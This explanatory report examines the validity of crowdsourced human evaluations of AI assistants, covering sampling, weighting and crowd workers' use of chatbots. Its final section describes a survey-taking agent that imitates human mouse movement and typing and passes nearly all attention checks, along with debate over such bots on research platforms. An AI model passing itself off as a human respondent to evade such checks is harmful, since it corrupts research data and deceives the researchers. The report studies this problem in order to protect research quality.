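# How valid are crowdsourced human evaluations of interactive AI assistants?

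## How a crowdsourced evaluation works and what validity means

In a crowdsourced evaluation of an AI assistant, a developer or researcher recruits people over the internet to use the assistant and treats their ratings and behaviour as evidence about it. Most of these people are crowd workers, who find short jobs on an online platform and are paid for each task or study. The people who join a study are its participants. This report covers interactive evaluations, in which each participant has a live conversation with the assistant. A turn is one user message and the assistant's reply, and a session is one sitting.

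Many tests of AI systems involve no live conversation. Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems*, call a test static if it looks at isolated inputs and outputs, and interactive if it follows an exchange over many turns or measures its effect on the user. Crowd workers also do static evaluations. For example, Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Dialogue Systems*, had workers score the replies in 100 turns taken from finished conversations about films. *Evaluating Multi-turn Human-AI Conversations* points out that someone who sees a single reply cannot see the benefit of a clarifying question, because the benefit comes later. The safety case for live conversation is that some harmful patterns consist of replies that each look harmless, and others appear only after several turns.

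### One evaluation from start to finish

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, a study that ranks 28 AI models by the preferences of 23,404 people. All three researchers work for Prolific, the company that supplied the participants, so they have an interest in the method looking good, but they document it unusually well.

The researchers recruited participants in the United States and Britain, filling quotas for 22 groups defined by country, age, ethnicity and political affiliation. Participants earned £9 an hour, and the median session took about 15 minutes. Each participant chose a topic and typed into a single box, which sent every message to two anonymous models at once. Conversations had to last at least three turns, and the median was six. Another AI model checked for one-word or copy-pasted messages, and participants had to leave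 the study after three warnings, which happened to fewer than 1.6% of the sample. At the end, participants picked the better model, or declared a tie, on four qualities and then overall.

The last step turns these votes into a ranking. The researchers' formula gives each model $i$ a skill $\theta_i$. When a participant compares models $i$ and $j$, the chance of each outcome depends on the advantage $\eta$, which is the gap $\theta_i - \theta_j$ plus an adjustment for the participant's age, ethnicity and politics:

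$$P(i \text{ wins}) = \frac{e^{\eta}}{e^{\eta} + e^{-\eta} + \nu}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu}{e^{\eta} + e^{-\eta} + \nu}$$

The number $\nu$ sets how common ties are. After fitting the skills to the votes, the researchers reweighted the result to match census figures. They reported that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models.

Other studies make different choices at nearly every step. In *Putting HUMANS first* (2026), each participant held one 10-minute conversation with one randomly chosen voice model, and only a fifth of the scenarios had no goals or instructions. In *Towards Credible Human Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialog Systems Using Interactive Setup*, Liu, Lange and colleagues at Amazon required at least ten turns, paid between $0.60 and $1 per conversation, and discarded 26% of the conversations for signs of low effort.

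### Where the people come from

Siro's study, Liu's and much other older research recruited workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk. It was an online marketplace for small jobs, many of which paid a few cents (The Next Web, *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI*, 2026). Amazon permanently closed it on 30 September 2026, after 21 years. New studies can no longer recruit its workers, but findings about them still matter for judging the studies that did.

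On Prolific, a researcher posts a study, estimates how long it will take, sets a reward and adds screening criteria, and people who match the criteria can take part. The platform requires at least £6 or $8 an hour and recommends £9 or $12. It calculates the hourly rate from the median time participants actually took, according to its page *Underpaying studies*. Prolific also warns researchers that studies that pay too little tend to attract a narrower range of participants.

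Developers can also hire raters through firms such as Scale AI and Mercor. TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* describes these firms as focused more directly on AI training, evaluation and specialist feedback.

Public comparison sites rely on unpaid visitors. The best known is Arena, which describes its procedure in *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*. A visitor types a request, reads replies from two anonymous models and votes for one. The site then reveals the names and draws new models for the next request. Arena's *FAQ* states that only votes cast before the names appear count towards the official ranking, and that the company earns its money by selling evaluations to AI developers and other businesses. Arena reports more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes, far more than any paid study. But these users select themselves, and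 a vote may rest on a single reply from each model.

### What a study can measure

Ratings are the easiest data to collect. *Evaluating Multi-turn Human-AI Conversations* describes a trial in which 201 Mechanical Turk workers wrote documents with the help of an anonymous assistant. Those whose assistant ran on CollabLLM, a model trained to collaborate over many turns, reported better documents and a better experience than those who used its base model. These ratings are evidence of what the writers thought of their documents, which may differ from the documents' actual quality.

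The transcript records what the assistant did, regardless of what the participant thought of it. A researcher can read it, hand it to other workers, or give it to a model judge, an AI model that scores conversations in place of a human rater. People who read transcripts also disagree. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of how well assistants support human agency, 468 Prolific workers assessed 900 replies. An individual worker's scores agreed only weakly with the average of the others ($\alpha$ = 0.32, where 1 would be perfect agreement), while a model judge agreed more closely with the workers' average (0.58). The researchers do not treat crowd workers as a source of ground truth on what an assistant did.

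The last thing an evaluation can measure is change in the participant, such as a shifted belief or a different decision. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that many harms can only be assessed this way. Detecting manipulative language in a reply, for example, does not establish that it influenced anyone's choice. Google DeepMind's manipulation studies, discussed in a later section, measure this kind of change. Measuring change costs more than collecting ratings because the researcher needs to know what the participant would have believed or done without the assistant, which usually requires a comparison group.

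### Construct, internal and external validity

Validity is a property of a claim drawn from a study, so the same study can support one claim and be useless for another. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) therefore names the property of interest and the claim about it before examining the evidence. Three kinds of validity matter most for conversations with crowd workers. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) takes their definitions from a standard 2002 framework by the methodologists Shadish, Cook and Campbell.

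Construct validity is whether a measure captures what it is named after. Siro and colleagues asked workers to score film recommendations separately for relevance and usefulness. Workers who saw only the request and the reply often treated the two as the same. Other workers also saw the user's next message, which might reveal that the user had already watched the film, and their usefulness scores differed more from their relevance scores. The first group's "usefulness" scores therefore largely measured relevance.

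An evaluation has internal validity if the assistant caused the difference that the researcher observed. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists dropout as one threat to it. In a chat study, for example, participants who find assistant A maddening might quit before rating it. A could then score higher than B because the participants who disliked it most are missing from the ratings.

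An evaluation has external validity if its result holds for other people, tasks and lengths of use. In HUMAINE, Mistral's Magistral Medium model ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over, so the first-place result from a study of young adults alone would not have held for older users.

Strength in one kind of validity does not make up for weakness in another. If an otherwise flawless experiment uses the wrong outcome measure, its results are trustworthy but do not answer the study's question.

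### Why a comparison needs less than a rate

The claim "participants prefer assistant A to assistant B" is much easier to support than "assistant A rarely harms its users". One reason is construct validity. A vote is very nearly the same as a preference, whereas a person can be harmed without knowing it. Also, many errors affect both assistants similarly, so they cancel in a comparison.

If replies appear in random order, a worker who always clicks the first one to finish sooner gives assistants A and B about the same number of votes. This narrows the gap between them but doesn't change which one is ahead. If the worker instead judges one assistant at a time, using a button for "appropriate", every careless click raises the score. Liu and colleagues ran both kinds of test in 2023 on four models from the GPT-2 generation. When workers compared two models, a large model beat a smaller one with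 the same fine-tuning data in every version of the test. When workers judged each model alone, the smaller one came top, with 94% of its replies marked appropriate against 83% to 87% for the three larger models. The single-model figures are rough because they rest on about a dozen conversations each, but the researchers plausibly explain the result by noting that such data give no way to tell a good model from a worker who approves everything. Participants in the two-model tests also favoured whichever reply appeared first, selecting it 55% of the time against 49% for the other, but random ordering spreads that bias evenly between the models too.

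The same logic applies to harm. Suppose an assistant harms a share $h$ of its users, that a harmed participant notices and reports it with probability $s$, and that an unharmed participant reports harm by mistake with probability $f$. The share of participants who report harm is

$$r = s\,h + f\,(1 - h)$$

and for two assistants in the same study the difference is

$$r_A - r_B = (s - f)(h_A - h_B).$$

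A comparison of two assistants ranks them correctly as long as harmed people report harm more often than unharmed people do. Suppose assistant A harms 2% of its users and assistant B harms 4%, one in ten harmed participants reports the harm, and nobody reports harm falsely. The study will find rates of 0.2% for A and 0.4% for B. The order and the ratio are correct, but both rates are ten times too low.

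This works only if the errors are the same for both assistants. If B is more persuasive and only one in fifty of the people it harms notices, B's reported rate falls to 0.08% and B looks safer even though it is more harmful. This problem is especially likely when the assistants differ in how persuasive or agreeable they are.

A preference ranking also does not measure how good the models are in absolute terms. In the HUMAINE formula, only the differences between models' skills affect the predicted votes. Adding the same amount to every model's skill therefore changes no prediction, so Petrova and colleagues fix the scale by making the skills sum to zero. If all 28 models became worse by the same amount, the ranking would not change. Participants declared a tie in 65% of comparisons on "trust, ethics and safety", compared with 10% for the overall winner. The researchers suggest that the models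 may have converged, or that ordinary conversation seldom reveals these qualities.

### A thousand conversations and no reported harm

In an invented case that the following sections return to, a developer has built an assistant that gives advice on health, money and relationships. The developer pays 1,000 crowd workers to talk to the assistant for 20 minutes each, then asks each worker whether the conversation harmed them. No one reports harm, so the developer calls the assistant safe for advice.

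That is a behavioural safety claim, a statement that an assistant does not harm users in a given way, or does so less often than a stated rate, in stated conditions of use. The developer has left out the kind of harm, the rate and the conditions. It has also tested only one assistant, so no errors can cancel. What the study found is narrower: among 1,000 paid workers from one platform, in one 20-minute session each with one version of the assistant, nobody reported harm. To get from there to "safe for advice", the developer needs all of the following to be true, and the next seven sections test them in this order:

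1. The workers resemble the people who will ask the assistant for advice, including those whom bad advice would hurt most.
2. The workers wrote their own messages and answers, and did not leave them to an AI model.
3. They paid attention, and the payment did not reward them for rushing or for saying what the developer hoped to hear.
4. The problems they raised were like the ones real users bring.
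5. Harm, if it comes, shows itself within 20 minutes.
6. A participant who received harmful advice would recognise it and report it.
7. Zero reports from 1,000 people is enough to rule out a rate of harm that would matter once millions use the assistant.

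## Who takes part, and whom they stand for

The developer of the advice assistant recruited all 1,000 workers from one platform. The workers' experience is evidence about the assistant's users only if the two groups are alike in whatever affects their risk of harm.

A crowd sample is an opt-in sample, made up of people who signed up. For a probability sample, researchers draw people at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population, such as a list of home addresses, so everyone on the list has a known chance of selection. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* bases this finding on a comparison of three American samples of each kind. In a 2026 talk, *Opt-in Online Research*, the pollster Gary Langer quotes advice from his profession's American association that researchers who use volunteer panels should avoid claims of "representativeness"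 altogether.

### Who is on the platforms and who uses assistants

Prolific advertises more than 200,000 active participants in *Don't let participant recruitment slow your research down*. Most live in rich countries. Prolific's main list has 40 countries and territories, none of them in Africa. It names 16 more where it has only small numbers of participants, including India, Indonesia and Kenya. *PLURAL* (2026), which built a dataset for aligning models with the values of different countries, recruited evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan but had to leave out Malaysia and Zimbabwe because Prolific had too few participants there.

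According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), more than half of ChatGPT's active users mainly write in a language other than English, most often Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic. A study conducted in English therefore leaves out the languages that most of these users mainly write in. Since 2023, use has grown fastest, in relative terms, in Africa and Asia.

Age is easier to match, because platforms let researchers set quotas for it. Pew Research Center's *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026) found in a February 2026 survey of 5,119 American adults that 49% use chatbots, ranging from 66% of those under 30 to 23% of those aged 65 and over. But filling a quota for older people does not guarantee typical older users. Only 6% of Americans aged 65 and over call themselves very or extremely confident with chatbots. That is about a quarter of the users in that age group,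 compared with nearly half of users under 30. Older users ask chatbots for medical advice at least as often as young ones do, so a study of health advice needs to include the less confident majority of older users. People who join online research platforms are probably not among them.

*Prolific data may misestimate some AI attitudes* provides the clearest evidence on education and familiarity with AI. It compares two samples of Americans who took the same survey in late 2024: 1,510 people on Prolific, recruited through the platform's "Representative Sample" option, and 1,099 people from panels run by Ipsos and other polling firms. The second sample was also made up of volunteers, but it had quotas for education and income as well as age, sex, region and ethnicity.

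| | Ipsos and other panels | Prolific |
|---|---|---|
| Did not finish high school | 10.4% | 0.7% |
| Bachelor's degree or higher | 38.7% | 51.4% |
| No religion, agnostic or atheist | 22% | 36% |
| Work with AI | 19% | 31% |
| Had talked with an AI or robot | 29% | 64% |
| No experience of AI or robots | 48% | 16% |

The gap in familiarity may have narrowed since, because chatbot use among American adults rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, according to Pew Research Center. There is no similar reason to expect the gap in education to close, and it already existed a decade ago, when a Pew survey found that American workers on Mechanical Turk were younger and better educated than working adults in general.

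Crowd workers also tend to be experienced study participants. *Representativeness and Response Validity Across Nine Opt-In Online Samples* gave the same survey to 13,053 people on nine platforms. Frequent study-takers were most common in the samples that least resembled the population, and they did better on checks of attention, effort and honesty. Samples with demographic quotas resembled the population more closely but did worse on those checks, perhaps because many participants answered on phones. Researchers therefore face a trade-off between careful participants and representative ones. A worker who has already tested several chatbots may also be harder to mislead than a newcomer, although the study did not examine this.

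Some groups of users are missing from crowdsourced evaluations. Prolific admits only adults and forbids studies with children even if their parents consent. OpenAI also leaves under-18s out of its published usage figures, so researchers can't tell from those figures how large this group is. No rule bars adults in crisis, but people in acute distress are unlikely to be looking for a 20-minute paid task, and researchers have ethical reasons to exclude them from experiments. A later section considers how many users are in crisis.

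### What HUMAINE found

These differences matter only if different people react differently to the same assistant. HUMAINE, the preference study used as an example in the first section, measured this for three traits. Petrova and colleagues ran a separate tournament for each of 22 groups: three age bands, four ethnic groups and the main political affiliations in each country. An algorithm paired models whose relative ranking was still uncertain, and each group supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons. A young Hispanic Democrat could take part in three tournaments and be paid separately for each.

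The researchers then pooled all the votes. Their formula includes demographic adjustments, which help separate the effects of age and politics on, for example, a young Democrat's vote. To summarise disagreement, they averaged the differences between each model's rank within a group and its overall rank. Among the 28 models, the average difference was 2.8 places by age, 1.5 by politics and 1.3 by ethnicity.

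Magistral Medium's ranking fell with participants' age, more steeply in Britain than in the United States. It ranked second among the youngest British participants and tenth among the oldest. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better among older participants. Older participants also found the models harder to tell apart. Those aged 55 and over declared an overall tie in 12.5% of comparisons, compared with 9.7% for those under 35.

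The sizes of these shifts need some caution because many of the lower-ranked models had scores too close to separate statistically. A model could move two or three places with hardly any change in how much people liked it. This affects all three traits, so the order of the traits (age first) is more trustworthy than the sizes of the shifts. The formula also assumes that the effects of age, ethnicity and politics add up, and some combinations were too rare to check this. The British data, for example, contain 26 observations from Black supporters of Reform UK.

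HUMAINE ranked age first among only three traits, and did not analyse gender, education or income. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), gender, education and cultural region were the most consistent predictors of the qualities people asked for in an AI system, while age mattered only occasionally. The two results can both be right, because HUMAINE recorded votes after a conversation and the other study recorded stated wishes. But a developer who reads HUMAINE and balances a sample by age alone may have balanced the wrong trait for their question.

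The HUMAINE researchers work for Prolific, which sells samples with demographic quotas and so benefits from evidence that demographics matter. They have published the data, so others can check the analysis.

### Disagreement in other studies

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had already found such differences in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They recruited 1,500 Prolific workers born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 live conversations with 21 models at the end of 2023. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the United States than overall. A small Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia, and a small Mistral model seven places higher in Africa. Some of this variation is noise, since random samples of 100 people also produced quite different rankings. The sample also leaned towards white, Western and educated people, and everyone in it spoke English.

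The models in PRISM are long out of date, but one of its experiments is still relevant. The researchers took random groups of 100 American participants, found the model each group rated highest on average, and calculated how well that model suited everybody else. Models chosen by all-white groups suited the population as a whole slightly better than models chosen by representative groups, but they suited non-white participants worse. The average rating over all users can therefore rise while a minority gets a model that suits it less.

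The standard early source on safety judgements is DICES, a dataset of people's ratings of existing conversations, not ones they held themselves. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, took 350 short conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. They asked 123 Americans, balanced by age and ethnicity as far as recruitment allowed, to judge every conversation, and dropped 19 raters for poor work. In one conversation, a user proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, report that 70% of Black raters but only 36% of white raters called this unsafe. The percentages are rough because the two groups had 23 and 25 people, but a majority vote of a mostly white panel could easily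 have failed to flag the reply as unsafe.

Balancing the panel also did not remove disagreement about which conversations were safe. Aroyo and colleagues had an in-house safety expert label each conversation as well, and the expert disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of them. In most of these cases, the expert labeled the conversation unsafe and the majority labeled it safe.

Quality control can make a sample less diverse if it removes raters for disagreeing with the others. Homan and colleagues treated an unusually high rate of disagreement as one sign that a rater was unreliable. They inspected each flagged rater by hand before removing anyone, which was wise, because a rater who notices a danger that others miss looks careless by that measure.

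The more recent *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) covers more countries. Its 15,000 participants came from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, in samples that the polling firm YouGov had matched to each country's population. They chose among written replies that expressed different values, such as religious or secular ones. Preferences varied widely within every country, so a hundred people from each of five countries would capture only part of the variation.

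In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), 3,500 people in ten countries chatted live with GPT-4o in their own languages across two studies. In the second study, the researchers gave 2,400 people in six countries more or less humanlike versions of the chatbot, varying features such as its name, tone, reply speed and warmth. Participants then played a game in which they could entrust points to the AI. Across the six countries combined, they trusted the most humanlike version no more than the least humanlike one.

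That average hid differences between countries. Brazilians reported more trust in humanlike versions, while Japanese participants reported less trust in a version with a humanlike name and manner but no added warmth. Each version had only about 100 participants per country, and the researchers call these comparisons exploratory. Still, separate studies in Brazil and Japan could have led to opposite advice about the same design. The conversations stayed on everyday subjects such as food, and the researchers left children, older adults and lonely people to future work.

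### Correcting a sample by weighting

If a sample has the wrong proportions, a researcher can correct them afterwards. Post-stratification divides the participants into groups, calculates the result for each group, and averages the results using each group's share of the target population. If $r_g$ is the rate of reported harm in group $g$ and $W_g$ is that group's share of the population, the corrected rate is

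$$\hat{r} = \sum_g W_g\, r_g$$

Suppose 70% of a sample is under 45 and 2% of them report harm, while 6% of the older participants do. The raw rate is $0.7 \times 2\% + 0.3 \times 6\% = 3.2\%$. If the assistant's users are half under 45 and half older, the corrected rate is $0.5 \times 2\% + 0.5 \times 6\% = 4.0\%$. The correction counts each older participant as 1.67 people and each younger one as 0.71. This reduces precision because the result depends more heavily on fewer people. With these weights, 1,000 participants give about the same precision as 840 in a sample that had the right proportions from the start.

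Researchers have to decide which population their participants should represent. Petrova and colleagues weighted HUMAINE to the American and British censuses, which suits the question of what the public would prefer. But a safety claim is about users, and Americans under 30 are almost three times as likely to use chatbots as those over 65. Census weights therefore give older people far more influence than their share of users would. Similarly, OpenAI's *2026Q1 update* (2026) reports that people under 35 sent the largest share of ChatGPT messages in early 2026, although older users' share was growing.

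User weights also go out of date, so a result weighted correctly for last year's users may be wrong for this year's. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that the share of Americans over 65 who use ChatGPT rose from 4% in 2023 to 10% in 2025 and 19% in 2026, though a change in the question accounts for some of the last increase.

### What weighting cannot repair

Weighting assumes that, within each group, the workers are like the users. In the example above, suppose that older workers are unusually experienced with AI, and that the true rate of reported harm among older users is 10%, not 6%. The true overall rate is then 6.0%, but the weighted estimate is still 4.0%, and nothing in the sample would reveal the error.

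The comparison of Prolific with the Ipsos panels suggests that such errors are common. After the researchers weighted both samples to the census, the answers still differed significantly on 82% of the questions. Some of those differences were probably small, since the samples were large, but 66% of the Ipsos sample supported a ban on developing sentient AI, compared with 57% of the Prolific sample. Prolific participants also saw less risk in AI. No combination of age, sex, income, politics and experience with AI reliably explained the gaps. For perceived threat, the measured differences between the samples predicted a gap in the opposite direction. These are attitudes, not experiences of harm, but people who see little risk in AI may well be slower to conclude that an assistant has harmed them.

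Weighting cannot correct for a group that nobody recruited, because there are no results from that group to weight. Suppose one in ten of the assistant's users is under 18, and the 4.0% rate of reported harm applies to the adults. The adults then contribute 3.6 percentage points to the overall rate. If 2% of the minors would report harm, the overall rate is 3.8%, and if 20% would, it is 5.6%. A study of adults cannot show which figure is more likely. Researchers could assume that minors resemble the youngest adults, but a safety study ought to test that assumption.

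Weighting makes no difference for the developer of the advice assistant, because nobody reported harm and so the rate is zero in every group.

### When the make-up of the sample matters less

Social scientists can answer much of this, because experiments compare people who received different treatments, and many such comparisons come out the same in very different samples. *Representativeness and response validity across nine opt-in online samples* repeated two classic experiments. In one, people's support for public spending depends on whether the question mentions "welfare" or help for the poor. In the other, people choose differently between the same medical programmes when the question counts lives saved instead of lives lost. Both effects appeared on all nine platforms, even Mechanical Turk, which had the worst data. *Generalizing toward Nonrespondents* likewise found broadly similar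 effects among eager and reluctant survey respondents.

A biased sample gives the right average effect if the effect is about the same for everyone, or if it varies only with traits that the sample has in the right proportions. Weighting can help correct those proportions. In the nine-platform study, weighting recovered the average effect of the "welfare" wording but not the differences between groups. Only the more representative samples showed that the effect varied by party, race and age.

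Some questions about assistants meet these conditions reasonably well. For example, a test with crowd workers will probably show which of two designs makes a confirmation button easier to find, even if the workers are all faster than typical users. Questions about harm meet the conditions less well, because harm is likely to depend on who the user is. A reply that doesn't bother an experienced user may seriously harm someone who is lonely or ill. Schimmelpfennig's results for trust differed between Brazil and Japan, and the Google DeepMind manipulation studies discussed later found differences between India, Britain and the United States.

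The argument is weaker still for live conversations. Everyone in one group of a survey experiment reads the same words, but an assistant's responses depend on what each participant writes, so different people receive different treatments. In PRISM, older participants brought up elections and travel more often than younger ones, and some models ranked high on controversial subjects but low in ordinary conversation. If a sample leaves out the people who ask about stopping their medication, it will contain few of the responses that could harm them, however many participants it has.

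## Workers who answer with an AI model

The developer of the advice assistant now has 1,000 transcripts and 1,000 answers to a question about harm. These are evidence about people only if people wrote the user messages and the answers, and workers paid a fixed sum per study can save effort by having a chatbot write for them. An AI-assisted response is an answer or message that an AI model wrote or materially shaped.

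The damage depends on how much the worker hands over. Some workers consult a chatbot on a few answers, perhaps to choose a rating or to word the comment that explains it. The conversation is then genuine and the transcript is still good evidence, but the rating is partly the opinion of a model that never took part. (An interactive evaluation even supplies the chatbot, since a participant can ask the assistant under test to write the comment about itself.)

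Other workers use AI text for the whole conversation. They copy each of the assistant's replies into another model, such as ChatGPT, and paste back whatever it suggests as the next message. The transcript then shows how the assistant handles a model's fluent questions about a problem that nobody has. The worker may still rate the conversation sincerely, but only as someone who watched it.

An automated respondent is an AI agent that completes a study with no person involved. Neither its messages nor its ratings are evidence about people. For example, bad medical advice cannot harm an agent, so the agent can truthfully report that a conversation did it no harm, but this doesn't show whether the same conversation would harm a person. Researchers also use AI models as simulated users on purpose, as a later section explains, but then they know which conversations had no human in them.

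### How common AI-assisted responses are

Early estimates of AI use among crowd workers came from summarising text, a task that is easy to hand to an AI model. In 2023, Veselovsky and two colleagues asked workers on Mechanical Turk to summarise scientific abstracts, and estimated from a text classifier and keystroke records that 33% to 46% of them had used an AI model. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) describes a repeat on Prolific a few weeks later, with 161 workers. The classifier in the repeat was trained to distinguish summaries written before ChatGPT existed from summaries by ChatGPT and GPT-4. It had no information about pasting, yet it labelled 55% of the summaries as AI-written when the worker had pasted text and 9% when the worker had not, so it was probably detecting real AI use.

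Asher, Gold and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, recorded the keystrokes of 928 Prolific participants between May and July 2025, during ordinary research that included some open-ended questions. Their software flagged anyone who pasted text or typed far too few characters for the length of the answer, and the researchers then checked by hand whether the participant could have typed it. About 9% of participants could not have typed their answers, despite measures to deter them. Some of these participants may have copied from a website or another person rather than an AI model.

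In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) gave a five-minute survey about drones and privacy to 50 people on Prolific and 49 on Mechanical Turk in the summer of 2025. They flagged 4 of the 50 on Prolific and 41 of the 49 on Mechanical Turk for admitting they used AI, copying a question and pasting in outside text, or pasting something into every open answer. Two in five of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses, which suggests that some were working together or were the same person.

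The lowest estimate comes from the largest dataset. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau et al., 2026) compared workers' ChatGPT histories with their Prolific records and found AI assistance in 1% of submissions.

| Study | Platform and period | Evidence of AI use | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and two colleagues | Mechanical Turk, 2023 | Classifier and keystrokes, summarising task | 33–46% of workers |
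| Veselovsky and colleagues | Prolific, 2023 | Classifier, summarising task | 33–35% of workers |
| Asher and colleagues | Prolific, 2025 | Keystrokes, checked by hand | About 9% of participants |
| Xu and Malkin | Prolific, 2025 | Pasting and self-reports | 8% of participants |
| Xu and Malkin | Mechanical Turk, 2025 | Pasting and self-reports | 84% of participants |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Prolific, 2022–2026 | Donated ChatGPT histories | 1% of submissions |

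Differences in task, platform and method explain most of the spread in these estimates. Summarising an abstract is tedious and a chatbot can do it easily, so workers have more reason to use one than in the many Prolific studies that involve little writing. Mechanical Turk also had much worse data than Prolific. In a pilot on Prolific, *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) found that 45% of participants copied or pasted, or tried to, on a page with an open question. That is an upper limit on AI use, because people copy text for many reasons.

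Self-reports vary as well. Stanford's business school describes a survey in which nearly a third of about 800 Prolific users said they had used AI in some of their survey work. Sehgal and colleagues put a similar question to 2,500 workers in July 2026, and only 11% of those asked directly said yes. Other workers received a list of statements and reported only how many were true, which hides each person's answer. This method gave an estimate of 14%, so embarrassment does not seem to explain the low figure.

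### What the donated histories contain

Sehgal and colleagues started with 767 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly and had already donated their chat histories to another project. In the summer of 2026, they asked these people for their Prolific records without saying why they had been chosen. They ended up with 408 workers and 712,930 submissions made between December 2022 and February 2026, or about 1,750 per worker.

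The researchers looked for ChatGPT messages sent between the start and end of each submission and found some for 12,564 submissions. They used another AI model to classify those exchanges, which identified 7,100 submissions where ChatGPT had supplied or materially shaped any part of an answer. The lead author labelled a random 100 of the 12,564 submissions and agreed with the model on 88.

Although 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, only 13.5% had done so on 2% or more of their submissions. Twenty-one people, 5% of the workers, made 64% of the assisted submissions. The published figures imply that even they used ChatGPT on only roughly one submission in 18. In 40% of the assisted submissions, the worker had a single exchange with ChatGPT, so these workers were mostly consulting it on particular answers. The researchers found no increase in ChatGPT use over the three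 years.

For anyone who collects ratings, the kind of answer workers get help with matters more than the total number of AI-assisted submissions. About 53% of assisted submissions involved help with a choice, a rating or another answer from a fixed range. 55% involved a question about the worker personally, such as an attitude, a preference or an evaluation, which a chatbot has no basis for answering.

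Researchers approved and paid for 99.6% of AI-assisted submissions, compared with 99.7% of the rest. They paid in all 60 cases where the instructions visible in the chat explicitly banned AI, so a worker who breaks that rule has little reason to expect a financial penalty. These answers may not have ended up in the published results, since a researcher can pay a worker and still delete the data.

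The 1% could be too low because three quarters of the workers also used another AI service, such as Gemini or Claude, more than once a month, and the researchers could not see those conversations. It could also be too high. The researchers could not see the final answers, so some workers may have asked ChatGPT and then ignored its response. People who use ChatGPT every week probably rely on it more than other workers do, and the count includes studies that allowed or even required AI. The donors were also volunteers. Those who declined to share their Prolific records used ChatGPT about as much as those who agreed, which is reassuring, but there is no such comparison for people who never donated a history.

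The 1% figure is an average over more than 127,000 studies, many of them presumably short and made up of multiple-choice questions, so it can't be used to forecast the rate of AI use in a particular study. The same workers could easily use AI on 1% of all their tasks and on 20% of the summarising tasks.

### The dispute over automated respondents

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an agent that takes surveys. He gave OpenAI's o4-mini model a persona, a memory of its earlier answers, a prompt of about 500 words, and software that moved the mouse, paused as if reading and typed with occasional mistakes. The agent passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, which are questions meant to catch participants who aren't reading. The instructions for one question were that humans should type 17 and language models should type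 the first five digits of pi. The agent typed 17 every time.

In a letter in the same journal, *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?*, Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues (2026) extended the warning to behavioural experiments. They suggested that bots might already be present in one of their own Prolific datasets, because its reaction times showed odd patterns. In *Online behavioral studies are safe for now*, Chetverikov (2026) reanalysed the data, compared them with data from a similar offline task, and concluded that the patterns were not a sign of bots. Van der Stigchel's team accepted this in *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, but published videos of bots that needed only prompting to complete three typical experiments.

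Westwood and Samuel Frederick had meanwhile answered the letter with an audit of one platform, based on typing speed and pasting. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that the audit was presented without its questionnaire or sampling procedure, and that the debate confuses people who use a chatbot with agents that work alone. They also distinguish between an agent that completes a survey when someone gives it a link, which is all Westwood demonstrated, and one that keeps an account on a platform, passes identity checks and takes study after study unnoticed. The journal rejected their reply in May 2026. One of the five authors works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but the distinction between the two kinds of agent is sound.

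To measure how common AI agents are among online respondents, Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) recruited 5,200 respondents from ten platforms for *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*. They detected agents in 11% to 16% of responses on Mechanical Turk and in at most 1% on every other platform. The detected responses were of poor quality and looked more like the output of old-fashioned scripts than of language models. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific paid for the study and supplied the detector, and Westwood objected that outsiders could not test the detector.

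An independent team has since found a similar pattern, using tests that it published. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) first tried 12 tests on several AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person. They kept the five tests that agents often failed and people rarely failed. Of the people tested in person, 2.4% failed at least one of the five. On Prolific, 6% of 200 respondents did, a difference that is not statistically significant. The rate was 9% to 20% on five other platforms and 41% on Mechanical Turk. Some of those who failed were surely people pasting text or looking things up, so these rates don't show how many respondents were agents.

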